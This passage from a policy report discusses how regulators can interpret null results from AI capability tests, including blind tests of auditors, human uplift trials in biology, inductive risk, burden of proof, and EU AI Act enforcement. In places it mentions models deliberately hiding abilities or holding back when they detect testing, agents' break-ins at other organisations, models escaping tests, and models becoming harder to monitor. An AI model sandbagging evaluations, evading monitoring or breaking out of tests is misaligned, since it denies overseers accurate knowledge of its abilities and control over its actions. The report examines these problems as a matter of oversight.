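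Laboratories rarely publish such measurements, as Kaur complains. AISI's blind test of auditors shows that making them is feasible, but it used models that were deliberately hiding an ability, so a regulator can't use its result as the detection rate for an ordinary test of an ordinary model.

Measured rates may not carry over to new models either. A planted ability may be easier to find than one that emerged from ordinary training, for example because it appears only in response to one type of question, or harder to find if the organiser has hidden it well. Evaluators will also probably work harder than usual if they know they are being checked. The organiser could reduce this problem by including the prepared models in the evaluators' normal work without telling them, with the developers' cooperation.

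A regulator could use the same exercise to check whether findings reach it. It would count a planted ability as missed if the evaluator identifies the ability but the official has not heard about it before the deadline.

### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose one evaluator detects 80% of capable models and another detects 70%, and both report that they found nothing. If their misses are independent, both will miss a capable model only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), and a regulator who initially saw a 30% chance that the model had the capability should now put it at about 2.5%. But if the second evaluator misses every model that the first one misses, the two together still miss 20% of capable models, and the regulator's estimate should stay at about 8%, where it was after the first report.

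| Second evaluator, after a first with 80% detection | Share of capable models that both miss | Probability of the capability after two null results |
|---|---|---|
| 70% detection, independent misses | 6% | 2.5% |
| 50% detection, independent misses | 10% | 4% |
| 70% detection, misses everything the first misses | 20% | 8% |

A second evaluator that is weaker but works differently can be more useful than a stronger one that repeats the first evaluator's mistakes. Two evaluators will tend to miss the same capabilities if they use the same tasks, the same software around the model, or the same restricted version of it, or if both rely on the same false assurance from the developer. Hiring a second team to rerun the first team's tests can catch errors in how they were run, but not a threat or tool they left out.

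A model that holds back during testing can make very different tests miss the same capability. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests combined can reveal. Ten evaluators would then learn little more than one, unless some of them could keep the model from recognising the test or could examine something other than its answers.

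A regulator can estimate how much two evaluators' misses overlap by giving both the same blind set. If the set included 100 capable models, the regulator would expect both evaluators to miss the same six or so if their misses were independent, and the same 20 in the worst case. Without such data, it would be safer to assume that evaluators with similar methods share most of their misses.

### Trials with people

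The designs above test what a model can do, but for misuse a regulator ultimately wants to know what people can do with it. A trial can measure this directly by randomly giving some participants access to the model and leaving the others with ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

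A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. They also recommend testing the model on its own to find out whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

A small trial can easily miss a real effect by chance, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the model makes no difference. A trial's power, or detection rate, is its probability of finding a significant difference when the true effect has a given size.

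Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, perhaps a fivefold uplift, and recruiting enough people for 95% power to detect it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the trial finds no significant effect, a regulator who started with a 30% probability of an effect that large should lower that to about 2%.

They also recommend following a non-significant result with an equivalence test. Like the one-sided test of a success rate, it starts from the assumption that researchers hope to reject, in this case that the effect is large enough to matter. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of a range of acceptable effects. A regulator worried about misuse mainly needs the upper test, since it doesn't matter if the model makes attackers less effective. If researchers can reject an uplift of fivefold or more, they can claim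 that the uplift is less than fivefold, but not that there is none.

Missing a dangerous model does more harm than raising a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once, which reduce false alarms but make real effects easier to miss. They want researchers to register their plans in advance so that nobody can choose the acceptable range after seeing the results.

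### What a randomised laboratory trial found

The largest public trial of this kind in biology took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site and its partners recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

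The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. With so few successes, moving just one from the internet group to the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.23.

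Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, far more than did. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator who had put the chance that the models doubled the odds at 30% should lower it only to about 22% after learning that the trial found no significant difference.

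Other results pointed to a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

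Whether this counts as a finding of absence depends on how much uplift worries the regulator. The upper limit for the main outcome is below five, so the data are inconsistent with the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example, but consistent with a doubling. The researchers did not set either threshold in advance for an equivalence test, so a regulator should treat even the conclusion about fivefold uplift with some caution.

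By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 240 participants to have a 95% chance of ruling out a fivefold uplift, if the models made no difference and about 6.6% of people succeeded without them. Ruling out a doubling would take about 1,280. Researchers could use fewer participants if they chose tasks at which more people succeed. But easier tasks would be less like the real threat, and a model's help with them might be weak evidence of whether it helps with the steps where people usually fail.

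The trial tested novices' ability to use AI as well as the AI itself. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. They named YouTube as their most helpful resource more often than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose. A skilled user might have noticed the mistakes or asked better questions. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

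### Applying the result to later models

Participants spent most of their time with models current in June 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, though GPT-5 arrived during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, and expect both models and people's skill with them to improve. If a newer model correctly answers the questions about DNA fragments that the trial's models got wrong, it could remove an obstacle that stopped participants in both groups, and the effect could be much larger than any earlier trend would suggest.

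Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a model's uplift from its benchmark scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Researchers would estimate the weights $\beta$ from earlier trials, then run new trials only for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast. This requires many comparable trials, and the weights can't be estimated from one trial in which people used several models at once. Models in mid-2025 beat experts on some biology benchmarks without giving novices a clear advantage in the laboratory. If uplift stays low until a model solves a particular problem and then jumps, a formula fitted to the low results would fail to predict the jump.

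The trial is more useful for planning the next one. Researchers can use its finding that few novices complete the central tasks with the internet alone to decide how many people to recruit, and they can use its list of intermediate steps to detect partial progress. They would still need a new comparison group, since search engines, videos and participants change. They would also need the developer to give them the model well before release. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. With a similar delay, a regulator would otherwise have to make its release decision months before seeing the results.

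## How sure a regulator has to be and who carries the burden of proof

In the running example, a null result from a test with a 90% detection rate still leaves a probability of about 4% that the model has the capability. Whether 4% is low enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which the test can't measure.

### The bar depends on the cost of a mistake

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Both of his examples were claims of absence. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers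 call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

A regulator can wrongly clear a model that has the capability or wrongly restrict one that lacks it. Let $R$ be how many times as costly the first mistake is as the second, and $p$ the probability that the model has the capability. Clearing the model has the lower expected cost when

$$pR < 1-p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < \frac{1}{1+R}$$

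If wrongly clearing a model is 100 times as bad as wrongly restricting one, the probability that the model has the capability must be below 1/101, or just under 1%, to justify clearing it. A probability of about 4% is too high. If a needless restriction counts as one unit of loss, clearing the model would have an expected loss of about 4.1 units, and restricting it about 0.96.

The table shows how demanding this becomes for a regulator who starts at 30%. The last column uses the earlier calculation for blind tests on prepared models, at 95% confidence.

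| Cost of wrongly clearing, relative to wrongly restricting | Highest acceptable probability | Detection rate needed | Capable models an evaluator must catch without a miss to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 77% | About 12 |
| 100 times | 1% | 97.7% | About 130 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.8% | About 1,300 |

For the worst harms, then, nobody could realistically show that a test is good enough to clear a model that the regulator initially thought was 30% likely to have the capability. The regulator would need other reasons to start with a lower probability, such as the model's failure at much easier tasks. If the regulator started at 5%, a detection rate of 81% would be enough at a cost ratio of 100.

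People will disagree about the ratio because they disagree about how likely a dangerous ability is to lead to an attack and how much the public loses when a useful model is restricted. Choosing the ratio is a political judgement, but if a regulator publishes the one it uses, others can at least check whether its decisions are consistent with it.

Regulators can also choose a middle option, such as allowing release with safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost 0.2 units and prevent 90% of the harm. At a probability of 4%, releasing the model with safeguards would have an expected cost of about 0.6 units, less than either clearing or restricting it. With these numbers, safeguards are the best choice when the probability is between about 0.2% and 7%. This option makes it easier to justify releasing the model in some form but harder to justify releasing it without safeguards, since the probability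 must then be below about 0.2% instead of 1%. It is of little use for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Can evaluators leave the costs to the regulator?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. This division of labour is attractive for AI testing because evaluators have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

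Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why scientists can't leave regulators to do all the weighing of false alarms against missed dangers. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real cancers. That choice affects the results before anyone calculates a probability from them.

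AI graders make similar choices. Suppose a model fails 297 of 300 attempts to write a laboratory protocol, and the other three protocols are borderline. If the grader counts those three as failures, the test rules out success rates above about 1%. If the grader counts them as successes, the test rules out only rates above about 2.6%. An evaluator who reports only the 1% figure makes a choice that the regulator could make if the report gave both figures.

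### Believing that a capability is absent and acting as if it were

In a 1992 book, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. People can't simply decide to believe something, but they can decide to accept it. A lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the defence without believing it.

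If there is a 4% chance that the model has the capability, an official could reasonably believe that it doesn't. The official could still refuse to rely on that belief to justify releasing the model's weights, because a mistake couldn't be undone, but might rely on it when deciding which models to test next, because a mistake there would do much less harm. A justified belief therefore doesn't settle what a regulator should do. Some philosophers think the stakes also affect what a person knows, but even on their view the official needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

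A regulator could make the difference clear in its written decision by stating what it accepts, for which purpose and until when. "For sales through the company's own interface, we will treat this model as unable to do X until its next update" commits the regulator to much less than "this model can't do X".

### Where EU law turns on absence

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office must presume, without other evidence, that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) has "high-impact capabilities". The model is then classed as having systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers can contest this classification by using evidence about the model's capabilities to show that it poses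 no systemic risk.

Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the condition for being classified as a systemic risk. The developer may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that aren't sufficiently substantiated, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer.

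Article 52 doesn't specify how probable the absence of systemic risk must be. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons, so a null result on weapons alone could not support a claim that a model poses none. But classifying a model as a systemic risk brings extra duties rather than a ban, so a mistaken classification harms the developer much less than a mistaken ban would. If the standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, this is a good reason to resolve doubts against the developer.

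A model trained with less computing power isn't presumed safe, and the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons".

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless they searched early enough but couldn't find a qualified evaluator, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Roughly, that second exception means the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, its possible routes to harm must not differ materially, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk.

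The second exception is an argument from ignorance. It lets a developer skip outside testing partly because the developer knows of no reason to expect more danger, but outside testing is one way to discover such a reason. If the quick benchmarks don't measure the ability to guide laboratory work, equal scores are weak evidence that this ability hasn't improved. The exception is reasonable for a smaller version of a well-tested model, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as a second null result.

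The Commission can also test a model itself if its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk or the developer's information is insufficient, Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). It can appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Access to the weights would let evaluators fine-tune the model.

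### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph reports that a think tank had recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can also call on the 60 independent experts of the Scientific Panel, and it has appointed an Oxford computer scientist whose role includes advising on model testing (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It still can't rerun every important test on every leading model, so it will depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators report.

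On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

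In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organisations, covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The EU AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

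In December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had evidently not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models over these incidents.

Questions are a sensible first step because an unnecessary question is only a small burden. An evaluation is a greater burden, and a recall greater still, so each needs stronger grounds. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman had already said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Questions, however, reveal only what the developer knows and is willing to state. Uuk describes an open letter that criticises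 how the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

Christoph notes that the Commission has also said it will place more trust in developers who sign the Code, while others can expect more requests for information. A signature may be some evidence of how carefully a company tests, but it is hardly evidence of what any one model can do.

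The break-ins also exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which exempts research. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. If it doesn't, developers might not have to answer to the AI Office about a model's dangerous abilities until after testing, even if those abilities first cause trouble during testing.

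California's frontier AI law doesn't require anyone to establish that a capability is absent. Large developers have to publish a safety policy, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that honestly reports a null result from a weak test can still release the model. In Britain, null results from the AI Security Institute inform ministers but don't authorise anyone to release a model.

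### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

The *standard of proof* is how much evidence is enough, and the *burden of proof* falls on whoever loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose nobody has tested a model and the regulator puts the probability of a dangerous capability at 30%. If developers carry the burden, the model stays off the market until they provide evidence that it lacks the capability, whereas if the regulator carries it, the model goes on sale.

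The burden of proof also affects how hard people look for dangerous capabilities. If a developer can sell its model unless someone finds a danger, it has no commercial reason to pay for a better test, but it does have one if it must show a high detection rate. This is a good argument for putting the burden on developers, who also know most about their models and profit from selling them. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show that the drugs work.

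Some advocates go further and say that companies should have to prove beyond doubt that their research won't cause human extinction. Nobody can prove absence beyond doubt, so this standard would stop all the research it applied to. Its supporters may accept that result, since they think a mistake would mean losing almost everything. But a regulator can put the burden of proof on developers without demanding certainty, by setting a standard they can meet, such as a probability below 1%.

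The drug comparison also has limits. A drug company tests a fixed dose for a stated use, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Small developers might be unable to pay for extensive tests. A regulator could require less testing from them if their models are far weaker than ones already on sale, because the weaker models are unlikely, even before testing, to have a new dangerous capability.

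### Should regulators wait for evidence of danger?

Opponents of early regulation want evidence of danger first. When California considered an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence. The same year, a group of researchers argued more moderately that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit to far-reaching rules.

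Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of evidence too high makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents could be used against them in court. If a regulator finds no record of a danger in a company's files, that advice may be the reason.

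A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the earlier calculation for failed trials, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and giving the authorities unredacted documents. Basing the required level of certainty on the consequences of being wrong supports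 this distinction, since a needless reporting duty is far less burdensome than a needless ban. Reporting prevents less harm directly, but it helps the regulator decide whether stronger action is justified.

Casper and colleagues also defend computing thresholds for process rules, arguing that the worst result of a badly placed threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. This is convincing for registration but less so for the EU's threshold, which also triggers duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The best counterargument is that such duties can become expensive before anyone knows whether they help. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do even the most burdensome things on the paper's list, such as risk assessments.

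### Do evaluations give false comfort?

Some critics think that evaluating AI models makes the public less safe. In their view, it reverses the proper burden of proof, because developers carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The critics also argue that officials who receive no warning may conclude that the situation isn't urgent, and that the effort spent on testing could have gone into passing laws.

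Whether a test makes matters worse depends on what the regulator would have done without it. The table compares policies for 1,000 models, of which 300 have the capability. Wrongly clearing a model counts as a loss of 100 units, and wrongly restricting one counts as a loss of one unit. The tests give no false alarms.

| Policy | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Release every model untested | 30,000 |
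| Release unless a test with a 30% detection rate finds the capability | 21,000 |
| Release unless a test with a 90% detection rate finds it | 3,000 |
| Restrict every model | 700 |
| Release unless a test with a 98% detection rate finds it | 600 |

Even the weak test helps if every model would otherwise be released, but even the 90% test does harm if regulators would otherwise have restricted the models, because it leads them to allow the release of 30 dangerous ones. The critics are right about any country where evaluations replace a ban that would have passed. Their case is weaker where no ban was likely, which has been the usual situation so far.

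Defenders of evaluations also point out that a law needs people who can carry it out. The AI Office could hardly appoint independent experts to test models if nobody had learned how. This addresses the complaint about wasted effort, but complacent officials could still treat a weak null result as permission.

### Are bounded claims enough?

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that evaluations can justify reliance as long as the claim is narrow and its assumptions are explicit. They focus on AI systems that make claims about people, such as whether a job applicant will stay for a year. Under their proposal, an institution would have to present a "Validity Case" that states the claim, the evidence, the assumptions and the permitted use. They don't discuss dangerous capabilities, but much of their approach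 also applies to them.

One reason to state assumptions is that different explanations can predict exactly the same observations. Mukundan and colleagues show that when this happens, more observations of the same kind can't reveal which explanation is true. For example, a regulator can't tell from failed trials alone whether a model lacks an ability or perfectly hides it, so the regulator needs to know what supports the assumption that the model was trying.

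They reject a universal accuracy threshold and want stronger evidence when the consequences are more serious. When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, they ask whether the same action would be justified across the whole range. For the evaluator who found a planted ability in 18 of 20 models, the probability that a model had the ability after a null result was between about 0.5% and 12%. With a limit of 1%, release would be justified at the low end of that range but not at the high end, so the regulator should get better evidence or allow a narrower use.

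If the evidence supports only a limited use, Mukundan and colleagues would permit only that use. For an AI model, that might mean access only through the developer's interface, with a particular set of tools. If an important assumption fails, they would suspend reliance and reconsider earlier decisions.

One part of Mukundan and colleagues' approach doesn't carry over to AI models. They insist that uncertainty must not count as proof of a bad personal quality, because people's dignity and opportunities are at stake. An employer, for example, shouldn't reject an applicant for dishonesty that nobody has established. A regulator who restricts a model because it might help make a weapon does no comparable wrong to the model, although the restriction burdens its developer and users.

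The main objection to limiting a claim's scope is that people ignore the limits. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a restriction recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use a system. Developers can enforce some limits through the interface, for example by blocking certain tools or closing accounts, but they can't do this for an open-weight model. A claim that a model lacks a capability "through this interface" can therefore justify a release through that interface, but an open-weight release needs a claim that covers everything users could do to the model.
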